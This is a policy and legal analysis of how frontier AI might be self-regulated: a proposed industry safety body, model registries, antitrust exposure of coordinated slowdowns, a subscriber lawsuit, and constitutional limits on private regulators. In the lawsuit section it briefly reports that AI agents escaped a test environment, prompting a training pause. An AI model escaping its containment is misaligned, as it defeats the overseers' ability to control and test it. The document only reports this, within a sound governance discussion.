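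Open-weight models need a different arrangement because their developers gain little from an American approval process. Thomas proposes that the supervising agency test these models at public expense and keep a registry of those it clears, so that each company using a model wouldn't have to repeat the tests. If a model failed, someone could propose a fix and pay for another test. Companies could deploy only registered models and would have to declare, under penalty, that they hadn't retrained them to weaken the safeguards or add dangerous abilities.

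The registry would help honest companies choose a safe model, and the declaration would give the government someone to punish, but neither would affect a person who downloads a model and tells no one. The agency would also have to keep up with frequent new versions, and some of SAFA's planners already doubt that CAISI has the resources for its current testing. If the agency found a danger after clearing a model, it could tell hosts to stop offering the model but couldn't delete private copies.

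Some people in the industry already fear that SAFA will give open developers little say. Supporters of open models argue that outside researchers can examine published weights, and that customers who run their own copy don't depend on a supplier that could cut them off. The worry about losing access is reasonable, since Anthropic had to disable Fable 5 in June because of US export controls. Outside scrutiny does help find flaws, but the publisher of an open model can't make everyone install the repaired version.

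In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, Gomez argues that more companies should have a say in the rules. His main example is credit ratings. In 1975 the SEC gave three rating agencies an official status but never published criteria for others to earn it. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez also cites European carmakers, who won an exemption from competition law in 1985 after arguing that cars were too complex and safety-critical for just anyone to sell and service.

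The comparison with rating agencies raises a fair concern about SAFA's plan to decide who qualifies as an auditor. SAFA could partly address it by publishing its criteria and accepting anyone who met them. But securities issuers paid for their own ratings, and more competition might have encouraged them to shop for the most generous agency. An open market in AI auditors would have the same weakness if developers chose and paid their own.

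Thomas's plan is harder to reconcile with Gomez's demand for a say. Foreign companies would have to follow the SRO's rules without votes or board seats, and companies that deploy open-weight models would have no part in the SRO. Thomas reasons that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test a US model's hacking abilities, and that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they didn't write. That is a good reason to keep foreign companies out of classified tests, but it doesn't explain why a Canadian company shouldn't have a vote on how to report incidents.

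### Levies and government contracts

Thomas's levy on computing providers would make outsiders help pay for the SRO, including through the use of foreign and open-weight models on American infrastructure. The levy would share the SRO's cost more fairly but wouldn't remove the incentive to ignore its rules. Suppose each of the six developers in the earlier example pays a levy of 2. If all of them adopt the safety rule, each gets 6 instead of 8. If one drops the rule, it gets 13 instead of 15, which is still 7 more than it would get by keeping the rule.

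A refund would change this by turning the levy into a penalty, though Thomas's plan doesn't include one. If each developer paid a levy of 8, refunded only to those that adopted the rule, adopters would still get 8 when everyone took part. A developer that dropped the rule would get 15 − 8 = 7. The levy would have to cover developers that own their data centers, such as Google, as well as those that rent computing power, and it wouldn't cover models that run abroad.

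The president could act sooner by making compliance a condition of federal contracts, as Thomas suggests. A developer would stay in if the contracts were worth more to it than breaking the rules. But the condition would work best on companies that already sell to the government, which include SAFA's founders. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, and a Chinese developer that gives its model away has no federal contract to lose. Large private buyers could add pressure. If banks refused to use models from developers that hadn't passed an audit, even a company with no interest in government work might want one.

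A binding membership rule, duties for hosts and a levy would all need new law, and the federal government has been moving away from binding requirements. According to The Next Web, a proposal for a mandatory 90-day review of new models became a voluntary 30-day window after the industry objected.

### Recognition between countries

Google proposes that countries eventually accept one another's approvals of their own companies' models. A developer could then avoid repeating similar tests in every market, and no company would have to show its secrets to a foreign government. The idea has some political support. AI executives and heads of government discussed an international standards forum, possibly led by the US, at the G7 summit in June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Twenty-one countries and the EU called on September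 22 for international oversight of frontier AI, Stan reported.

Recognition would allow free riding again, this time by countries. A government that wanted its own AI company to succeed could pass the company's models too easily, while other countries shared the danger. Countries could reduce this risk by using the same tests and letting one another's examiners repeat a sample of them. Canadian provinces did something similar for the electric grid when they adopted NERC's standards under their own laws.

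An agreement among the G7 wouldn't include China, where the best open-weight models come from. The US and China would each have to trust the other's tests, or at least be able to check them. It would be easiest to start with open-weight models, because both governments can already download the same files and compare results without asking for a company's secrets.

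## Antitrust law and the risk of a cartel

SAFA's members could pressure outsiders by persuading cloud hosts and banks to refuse any model that hadn't passed SAFA's tests. Because the members are competitors, a rejected developer could sue them for organizing a boycott if they arranged the refusals privately, but they would face little legal risk if Congress required the refusals.

The Sherman Act of 1890 is the main federal antitrust law. Section 1 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade", which the Supreme Court reads as covering only unreasonable restraints, because almost every contract restrains somebody's trade. A company acting alone can't break Section 1, so Anthropic could delay a model because its own staff are worried, but if it and OpenAI promised each other to delay, that would be an agreement between competitors. Courts can also infer an agreement from behavior, though copying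 a rival is legal in itself. The Nasdaq dealers who all avoided quoting prices in odd eighths were close to the line between copying and agreeing.

Customers who lose money can sue for three times their loss. Suppose that 20 million people pay $20 a month for chatbots, and an illegal agreement makes the service worth 5 percent less to them for a year:

20 million × $20 × 0.05 × 12 = $240 million

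The companies would owe $720 million. The customers could collect all of it from any one of them, and that company couldn't make the others pay a share.

### How courts judge an agreement

Courts treat some agreements as illegal without asking whether they did any harm in the particular case. These include price-fixing, even if the fixed price was fair, as well as bid-rigging, dividing up customers and some boycotts.

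Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harmed competition. The defendants must then show that it also helped competition, for example by giving buyers better information. If they do, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Courts sometimes shorten this analysis when the harm is obvious.

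An AI safety body could do many things, and the legal risk varies a lot:

| What members agree to do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Share reports of accidents and near misses** | Low | Everyone can fix the same flaw, but reports must leave out prices and release plans |
| **Write common tests and publish the results** | Low to moderate | Buyers learn more, but members could design tests that suit their own models |
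| **Refuse to certify a model** | Moderate, or high if customers can't buy uncertified models | The refusal may exclude a competitor |
| **Delay releases together** | High | Customers wait longer for better products |
| **Slow down training together** | High | Members stop competing on what customers most want, a more capable model |

No court has ruled on an agreement to slow AI training. Plaintiffs would compare it to a limit on output, which courts usually condemn outright, and developers would answer that it is too unusual to condemn without closer examination. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent even a verified pause of the kind Anthropic had raised.

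Most of SAFA's known plans belong in the first two rows. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal constraint on private AI governance. It recommends transparent procedures, due process and strict limits on what members share. SAFA could have its own staff collect incident reports and keep members' release dates out of every meeting.

### What the Supreme Court expects of private rule-makers

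In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas. Silver wasn't a member of the exchange but needed the lines to trade with firms that were. The exchange gave him no warning or hearing and refused to tell him why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken the antitrust laws. Its duty to regulate its members under securities law might have excused a justified boycott, but the exchange couldn't rely on that duty because it had denied Silver any chance to respond.

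The Court limited this lesson in a later case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), holding that a buying cooperative could expel a member without a hearing if the cooperative had no market power and the member could compete without it. SAFA would have more reason to worry, since its founders are among the largest AI developers. It should give a rejected developer written reasons, the test data and an appeal to people who don't work for a rival.

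Safety is a weak defense to an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competition on price would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that argument. Congress had already decided in favor of competition, the Court held, so defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

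A joint slowdown would be hard to defend under antitrust law, because developers would justify it by saying that racing is dangerous, which is an argument against competition itself. A common test is much easier to defend, because it can help competition as well as safety. A hospital, for example, can make a better-informed choice between two models if it can compare their error rates.

Two other cases concern companies that misused a safety standard against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a boiler code that many states and cities have made law. In early 1971 a small company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from the leading manufacturer of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. An executive of that manufacturer was vice chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the committee's chairman worked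 out a question to send to the society, and the chairman wrote the reply, which implied that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff showed the reply to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had used its authority, even though the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it.

Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its model code, which most state and local governments adopted. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that they had only been trying to influence governments, which antitrust law allows. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected this defense because they had packed a private body's vote.

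SAFA would face both dangers if engineers on loan from its founders wrote and interpreted its tests. Under the Hydrolevel ruling, SAFA could be liable for what a single volunteer did in its name. It should keep developers' employees from ruling on a direct rival's model and limit the votes of any one commercial interest.

Government backing doesn't automatically exempt a self-regulatory body from antitrust law. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practicing dentists, sent at least 47 letters ordering people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth. The board was a state agency and claimed the immunity that states have from antitrust law. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active competitors gets this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor can't be a competitor itself, must have the power to veto or change a decision,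 and must actually review the decision's substance rather than merely be able to.

The dental ruling applies to state bodies, so it wouldn't directly govern a federal AI regulator. But it would matter if California let developers run a licensing board, and it sets a good standard for any supervisor. An agency that approved everything SAFA sent it would add little protection for the public and perhaps little for SAFA.

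### When carmakers held back together

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. Los Angeles had severe smog at the time, and the carmakers had been working on the problem together since the 1950s. They had agreed to share their patents free of charge. The government alleged that they had also agreed that no company would install or advertise a device before the others were ready.

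The government said the carmakers could have fitted cars nationwide with a device that captured engine fumes for the 1962 model year but agreed to wait until 1963. They also told California that controls on exhaust gases couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 California approved four devices made by other companies, and the carmakers then fitted their own to 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court ruled on the facts. The settlement barred them from restraining one another's work on pollution controls.

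The patent agreement took away the reward for inventing a better device first, because the company would have had to give it to its rivals. A company that kept quiet about such a device also avoided showing regulators that stricter rules were feasible.

In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the arrangement. The companies had the technology to exceed the legal requirements. Some of their talks on technical standards had been legal.

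Antitrust enforcement therefore protected public health in both cases, which weakens the common assumption that antitrust law and safety conflict. Similarly, Europe's antitrust chief said in 2026 that competition in AI mitigates risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. AI developers could repeat the carmakers' mistake by agreeing on a modest test and treating it as the most anyone should do. SAFA's standards should be minimums, and every member should remain free to use stronger safeguards, publish more about its models and tell a legislature that stricter rules would work.

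The carmakers' case is a limited precedent for a slowdown because the carmakers held back a safety device, while AI developers propose to hold back the dangerous product. A closer parallel would be an agreement to sell fewer polluting cars. That would have been better for Los Angeles, but it would still have been an agreement to limit output.

### Legal protection and its limits

In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law, although price fixing is normally illegal. Congress had given the SEC power over the commissions and the SEC had actively used it, so a court applying antitrust law could have contradicted the regulator. Lawyers call this implied immunity. In a 2007 case the Court asked whether the conduct was central to what securities law regulates, whether the SEC had authority over it and used it, and whether antitrust suits would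 create conflicting demands. A supervised SRO for AI could qualify for similar treatment, though Congress could avoid years of argument by writing the immunity into the statute. SAFA has no statute or supervising agency, so it can't claim any such immunity.

Two existing laws would help SAFA more. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress has since extended to joint production, requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason. If a venture notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of its founding, the act also limits a winning plaintiff to actual damages, which would reduce the award in the chatbot example from $720 million to $240 million. Developers could use the act for shared research on safeguards, but it doesn't generally protect a promise to stop research outside the venture.

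In 2004 Congress gave similar protection to organizations that develop standards. This would cover SAFA's writing of a standard and testing of products against it, if SAFA followed an open process, balanced the interests involved and offered appeals. Three developers writing rules for everyone else would probably not meet those conditions. The protection also covers only the organization, so SAFA might owe single damages while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still owed triple damages.

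A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. The electric power industry got a business review letter in 2000 for a plan to share information about cyberattacks. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised answers within a week for public health projects, so they can move quickly. But a letter doesn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, and the department can change its mind.

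The Defense Production Act offers more protection from antitrust claims. Under Section 708, if conditions may threaten the national defense, the president or a delegate may bring competitors together to draw up a voluntary agreement under government supervision. The attorney general must then find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Once the government publishes the agreement, companies have a defense against antitrust claims over what they do to carry it out, including claims by private plaintiffs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this process for medical supplies in 2020.

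Thomas suggested this route for common testing guidelines. It wouldn't require a new law, but the administration would have to want the agreement. The companies would have to prove they had stayed within its terms, and it would lapse after five years unless the government renewed it. Nobody could force an outsider to sign. A program to test models for help with cyberattacks would fit a defense statute fairly easily. An agreement to train less capable models would be harder to justify because officials could argue that it weakened national defense.

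Some lawyers think antitrust law already leaves developers enough room to cooperate on safety. Felstead (2026) argues in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers have the tools to calm developers' fears about antitrust. Miller thinks, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that companies can do more safety work together than the debate over an antitrust waiver implies. This view is convincing for tests and incident reports, but much less so for a joint delay.

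### The waiver and the lawsuit

The argument about a waiver began on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that capabilities improve slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. Amodei wrote that the US government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (reported in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Aidan Gomez of Cohere made his "cartel" accusation the next day.

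Sam Altman answered that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Altman was probably right that the companies could discuss common tests without an antitrust waiver, and Amodei was right that coordinating the pace of development is riskier. An agency can promise not to sue, but it can't waive the Sherman Act, so others could still sue. Wider protection has to come from Congress or an existing statute such as the Defense Production Act.

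Four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in northern California on September 18. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes their argument, which treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. They want triple damages for a nationwide class of paying subscribers and an order to stop the coordination.

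The complaint alleges an agreement between the companies that was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and it contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Antitrust law protects such lobbying even when competitors do it together.

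In early December the suit was less than three months old and still at an early stage. The plaintiffs will find it hardest to prove an agreement. A chief executive can praise a rival's essay without promising anything, and companies can discuss standards for weeks without agreeing to train models more slowly. The plaintiffs also have to show that a slowdown happened and made their subscriptions worth less. Fortune reported in September that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a test environment, and Anthropic delayed training a model in November. Each company could say that it acted alone for its own reasons. If the judge lets the case proceed, though, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages, which might reveal more than the public statements do.

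Part of their argument is that asking about the law is evidence of guilt. If courts accepted this, the effect would be bad, because companies would ask less often, and in private.

### What the government and the experts think

Earlier in 2026, senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Amodei's request drew much more attention to the idea, and the Trump administration's first response was hostile. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, stressing that this was his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was also concerned that the rules would protect established companies from challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

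Another senior US official said that antitrust enforcers needed to hear more about joint safety work before deciding whether it was a problem. But the administration also dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", or trying to shield their business from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. These remarks leave room for common tests but very little for a joint slowdown. They aren't a formal Justice Department ruling on SAFA, so its founders should ask for a business review letter before launching it, which would give them a much clearer answer.

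In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' answers to a question about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, and one asked that the agencies reply promptly. Another wished they had more confidence in the current agencies. At least one expert was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

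The experts disagreed about whether safety can count in the companies' favor. Some thought the rule of reason could already handle legitimate cooperation. One objected that agencies would have to weigh lost competition against a benefit unrelated to competition, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. If that expert is right, companies couldn't successfully defend a joint slowdown in court on safety grounds, however strong their argument. Another concluded that governments should regulate AI in advance. The Chamber, which represents businesses, chose the panel, so its summary isn't a representative poll, but that also makes the panel's reluctance to support an antitrust exemption notable.

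*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) is harsher and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". That suspicion has some basis even if Amodei's fear is sincere, because a sincere company can still prefer the rules that suit it best.

### Would safety rules raise rivals' costs?

Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company supports an expense that hurts its competitors more than itself. Suppose that required tests cost $20 million per model. An established developer with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent of that revenue to test one model, while a start-up with $200 million would spend 10 percent. If the start-up gave up and this saved the established developer $100 million in profit, the developer would be $80 million better off after paying for its own tests.

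The case against the leading developers is stronger than this arithmetic suggests. They know which tests their own models pass, their former employees are likely to work for the body that writes the tests, and they can survive delays that would bankrupt a company with six months of cash. They could also block competitors without lying about safety. The steel companies could find real fire risks in plastic pipe, and an AI developer could find real risks in almost any competitor's model. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* goes further, saying that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition".

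A joint slowdown could also benefit the leaders without raising anyone's costs. Each spends heavily to keep up with the others. If they all agreed to train less, they could save much of that money and keep their customers, as the carmakers saved money by not competing on pollution controls.

The best reply to the cartel concern is that many proposed rules fall mainly on the leading companies. In a post archived by The Code, Anthropic says that it tries to design rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. It cites the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53 and its own support for stricter government tests of frontier models than of weaker ones. A start-up below the frontier would avoid most of the expense and could catch up while the leaders waited, so proposing such rules would be a poor way for a leading company to protect its lead.

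Anthropic overstates its case when it says SB 53 completely exempts companies below the threshold, since smaller frontier developers still have to report serious incidents. A threshold also does little for companies just above it or those that hope to grow past it. But Anthropic's reply is enough to refute the claim that safety rules must be a trick. Kahn (2026) adds in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries have thrived under safety regulation.

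The reply is much more convincing for tests than for a slowdown. Leaders who slow down while outsiders are free to overtake them take a commercial risk, but that risk disappears if they also persuade the government to hold back everyone else. Ferguson's suspicion is therefore most justified when the same companies ask for both an exemption and binding limits on newcomers.

SAFA could remove much of the cost advantage by charging for tests according to revenue. In the example, the two companies' tests together cost $40 million. If both paid the same share of revenue, the start-up would owe about $160,000 and the established developer would pay the rest. The founders would then have little to gain from making the tests needlessly expensive, because they would pay for nearly all of them.

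## Constitutional limits on private regulators

Congress could remove much of the antitrust risk by giving an AI body legal power over developers, but the Constitution limits how it can do this, mainly through the private nondelegation doctrine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026), the federal government may not give a private body unsupervised authority, and may use the body's help only if a federal agency has "authority and surveillance" over it.

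The doctrine does not apply to a purely voluntary body, because such a body uses no government power. If SAFA expelled a member for skipping a test, for example, it would be enforcing an agreement the member signed. The doctrine would apply if Congress required developers to join SAFA and follow its rules, because SAFA would then be exercising power that came from Congress.

A law could also exceed this limit without requiring anyone to join SAFA. If it told developers to follow whatever standards SAFA currently published, SAFA could change their legal duties by editing those standards. Congress could more safely copy one version of the standards into law, but that version would soon be out of date.

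### The coal cases

In 1935 Congress tried to stop coal companies from lowering wages to undercut one another. If the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agreed on maximum working hours with the representatives of more than half the miners, every other producer had to accept the same hours. A similar rule covered minimum wages in each district. In Carter v. Carter Coal (1936), the Supreme Court struck these rules down and called them "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The rules violated smaller companies' right to due process because large producers could have used them to impose costs on these rivals.

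Congress then passed a new law under which boards of producers proposed minimum coal prices to a federal commission. The commission could approve, reject or change the proposals. The Court upheld this arrangement in Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins (1940) because the producers only assisted the commission, which set the prices.

The Court applied the same idea in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Telecom companies pay into a fund that makes phone and internet service more affordable. A private nonprofit estimates how much the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the charge. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the nonprofit's figures. The Court thought it was enough that the figures couldn't take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

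This standard is more lenient than the one the Court set for North Carolina's dental board, whose antitrust immunity depended on state officials actually reviewing its decisions. An agency with few AI experts could therefore approve an AI body's rules after a brief review, and the rules would probably survive a nondelegation challenge.

### The fight over horse racing

Horse racing has produced the most relevant recent cases. In a 2020 act, Congress gave a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority (HISA), the power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve each rule, but it could only check whether the rule was consistent with the act. When people objected to HISA's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question HISA's judgment.

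In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that this gave HISA too much power. Congress amended the act within weeks. The FTC can now "abrogate, add to, and modify" HISA's rules, a power that Congress borrowed from the securities law that governs FINRA. The amendment largely settled the argument about rulemaking, but the appeals courts went on to disagree about enforcement:

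| | HISA's rulemaking after the amendment | HISA's enforcement | After the Supreme Court's 2025 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fifth Circuit** | Upheld in 2024 | Struck down in 2024 | Same result in June 2026 |
| **Sixth Circuit** | Upheld in 2023 | Upheld in 2023 | Same result in December 2025 |
| **Eighth Circuit** | Refused to block it in 2024 | Refused to block it in 2024, with one judge dissenting | No new ruling by June 11, 2026 |

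In October 2024, the Supreme Court put that year's Fifth Circuit ruling on hold, which let HISA keep operating. On June 30, 2025, it set aside all three courts' judgments and told them to reconsider in light of Consumers' Research. HISA welcomed the orders because the only decision against it was now "off the books". But the Supreme Court had not ruled on the merits, and a year later the Fifth Circuit struck down HISA's enforcement powers again.

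In *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Judge Duncan (2026) objected that HISA and its private contractor could investigate, search, charge and fine people before the FTC had any say. By then, HISA's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. In one case, private investigators searched a trailer from which a veterinarian had forgotten to remove two buckets of a newly banned substance. The veterinarian was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

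Duncan compares HISA to a club of car enthusiasts that a city allows to stop and ticket speeding drivers. The mayor might cancel a ticket later, but anyone would still say the club enforced the speed limit. Many people would also settle for a smaller fine instead of appealing, so no public official would ever examine their cases.

Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton of the Sixth Circuit found that HISA "lacks the final say", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025). The FTC can reconsider a penalty from scratch. In the Sixth Circuit's view, the FTC could also require HISA, by rule, to get permission before bringing a case. Because the challengers were attacking the whole act, they had to show that no use of it would be valid. Duncan answers that Congress gave enforcement to HISA, and an agency can't reassign it by rule.

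Duncan has the better argument on lawsuits, because HISA can ask a federal court to stop a violation and the act gives the FTC no part in that decision. Fines are a closer question, since the FTC can suspend a fine during an appeal and then cancel it.

By September 2026 parties in both cases had asked the Supreme Court to intervene, and the Justice Department wanted it to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The department's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes HISA as a private entity that may "assist" the FTC in enforcing the act. Duncan would say that HISA enforces the act itself, with occasional help from the FTC. Congress should write any AI law to satisfy the Fifth Circuit, because a developer based in Texas could bring its challenge there.

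### Expulsion before the SEC can review it

Duncan distinguished HISA from FINRA because FINRA's supervisor, the SEC, has much stronger powers. The SEC can investigate brokers, enforce FINRA's rules itself, take away FINRA's enforcement role and remove its directors for cause. It can also sue offenders in federal court, which FINRA can't. The FTC has no comparable powers over HISA. Duncan did not decide whether FINRA's arrangement is constitutional.

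The federal appeals court in Washington had already found a probable flaw in that arrangement, which was that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. In 2023 FINRA opened a fast-track case to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage that it accused of violating an earlier order thousands of times. Alpine could have appealed an expulsion, but a brokerage that can't trade soon loses its customers and staff, so winning months later might have been worthless.

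In November 2024 the court ruled that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that letting FINRA expel a member before SEC review gave a private body too much power. It barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or Alpine's deadline to request review had passed.

The ruling was preliminary and narrow. The court let FINRA continue the hearing, and it did not decide whether FINRA may impose lesser penalties before the SEC reviews them, or whether the Constitution requires the government to appoint FINRA's hearing officers. One of the three judges would have stopped the whole proceeding. Alpine took its broader claims to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear them in June 2025.

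An AI body would have the same problem when suspending a model. A start-up with only one model might not survive a long suspension, so it would have a strong case for review before the suspension took effect. But if the model was helping people break into hospitals' computers, nobody would want to wait months for an appeal. Congress could let the agency issue emergency orders itself. The AI body's staff would send their evidence to an agency official, who could suspend the model the same day and hold a hearing soon afterward. The NRC used a similar power to shut down Peach Bottom.

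### Who may appoint and fire the people in charge

In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026), Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation, argues that FINRA violates the Constitution's Appointments Clause no matter how much the SEC reviews it. He concludes that Congress can't copy FINRA for AI.

Morgan starts from the framers' decision to give executive power to one president instead of several equals. A president needs help, but helpers who depended on Congress might refuse to carry out the president's instructions. If presidents could choose their helpers without anyone's approval, a bad president could fill the government with incompetent or dishonest people. The Appointments Clause therefore has the president nominate senior officers and the Senate confirm them, though Congress can allow a simpler process for less senior officers. FINRA examines brokers,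 enforces federal law and writes rules, yet none of the people in charge of this work were appointed in that way. Morgan also objects that FINRA denies brokers some Bill of Rights protections.

The foundation made the appointments argument in a summer 2026 brief in Kielczewski v. SEC. The argument depends on treating FINRA as part of the government. In 1995, the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, was part of the government because Congress had created it by special law for public purposes and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The Fifth Circuit applied this test to HISA and found it private because its founders had incorporated it in Delaware before the act passed and it chooses its own directors. FINRA would probably also count as private, since the government doesn't appoint its governors.

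A racetrack company in the HISA case argued for a different test, under which anyone with a lasting position and significant federal authority would be an officer. Morgan's argument depends on a similar test. It reflects a reasonable worry that Congress could otherwise avoid Senate confirmation by giving the government's work to a corporation. Duncan replies that the private nondelegation doctrine already prevents this by requiring an agency to control the corporation. He adds that a lower court can't replace the Supreme Court's test. Morgan's objection is therefore a serious prediction of how the law might change, but it overstates current law.

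The Amtrak test also limits how much control Congress can add. In 2015 the Supreme Court again treated Amtrak as governmental, this time because the political branches controlled its board, defined its mission and supervised its budget, among other things. If the government appointed an AI body's board and set its budget, a court might treat the body as an agency and require its leaders to be appointed as the Constitution prescribes. Thomas's July design would probably still count as private, because the supervisor could veto independent governors but not choose them. Hassabis's board of experts is harder to classify without knowing who would appoint it.

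Congress could instead make the body openly governmental, as it did with the board that oversees company auditors. The SEC appoints that board's five members. The original law let the SEC remove them only for good cause, and the president was understood to need good cause to remove SEC commissioners. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down this double protection because it left the president with too little control, but let the board continue. If Congress creates an AI board of this kind, it should let the supervising agency dismiss members freely.

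Trump v. Slaughter concerned the supervisor's own independence. President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without claiming misconduct, and the issue was whether Congress can protect the heads of such agencies from being fired at will. Thomas's July proposal assumes that it can't. If Congress can't, the president could dismiss an AI supervisor for being too strict with a favored company. That would weaken Morgan's complaint about unaccountable power, but it would also make the body's rules less stable from one administration to the next.

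Even a properly appointed board could have conflicts of interest. Horse owners and trainers argued that HISA violated due process by letting industry members regulate their competitors. The Fifth Circuit rejected this claim because the act bars people with a financial interest in the racehorses from HISA's board, and the challengers had no proof of self-dealing. Thomas's board couldn't rely on the same defense because developers would elect some of its governors. Agency approval and an independent majority would help, but the elected governors should also stay out of any case about a competitor.

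### Fines and the right to a jury

In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court limited the use of agency judges to impose fines. The SEC had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, and fined him and his firm $300,000 without going to court. The Court held that they had a right to a jury because a civil fine is a type of punishment that courts of law traditionally imposed, and the SEC's accusation closely resembled an ordinary fraud claim.

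A claim that a developer lied to an auditor would also resemble fraud, so an agency would probably need a jury trial to fine the developer. A fine for skipping a safety test might not require one. In 1977 the Court allowed a federal agency to fine employers for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created new safety duties that ordinary courts had never enforced. Jarkesy narrowed that precedent but did not overrule it.

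Jarkesy was about a government agency, so it doesn't settle whether a private body's fines require a jury. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the challengers in the Eighth Circuit case, argues that the government can't deny a jury trial to people who face crushing fines by sending them to a private association. That argument is strong if the law compels people to join the association. It would be weaker against a body whose members had freely agreed to pay fines, because people can give up the right to a jury by contract.

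Congress could avoid most of this trouble by having the agency seek large fines in federal court. A jury trial would take months, but a fine for past conduct, unlike an order to suspend a dangerous model, can wait. The AI body could still require extra testing, which is meant to fix a problem rather than punish a developer financially. A developer could challenge that requirement too, but Jarkesy would offer much less support for its case.

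### Four rules for an AI body

The cases suggest four rules for a compulsory AI body:

1. **The agency approves every rule before it takes effect.** This includes minor changes, even though FINRA's can take effect at once.
2. **The agency can change or repeal any rule and write its own.** The original horse racing act failed because the FTC couldn't do this.
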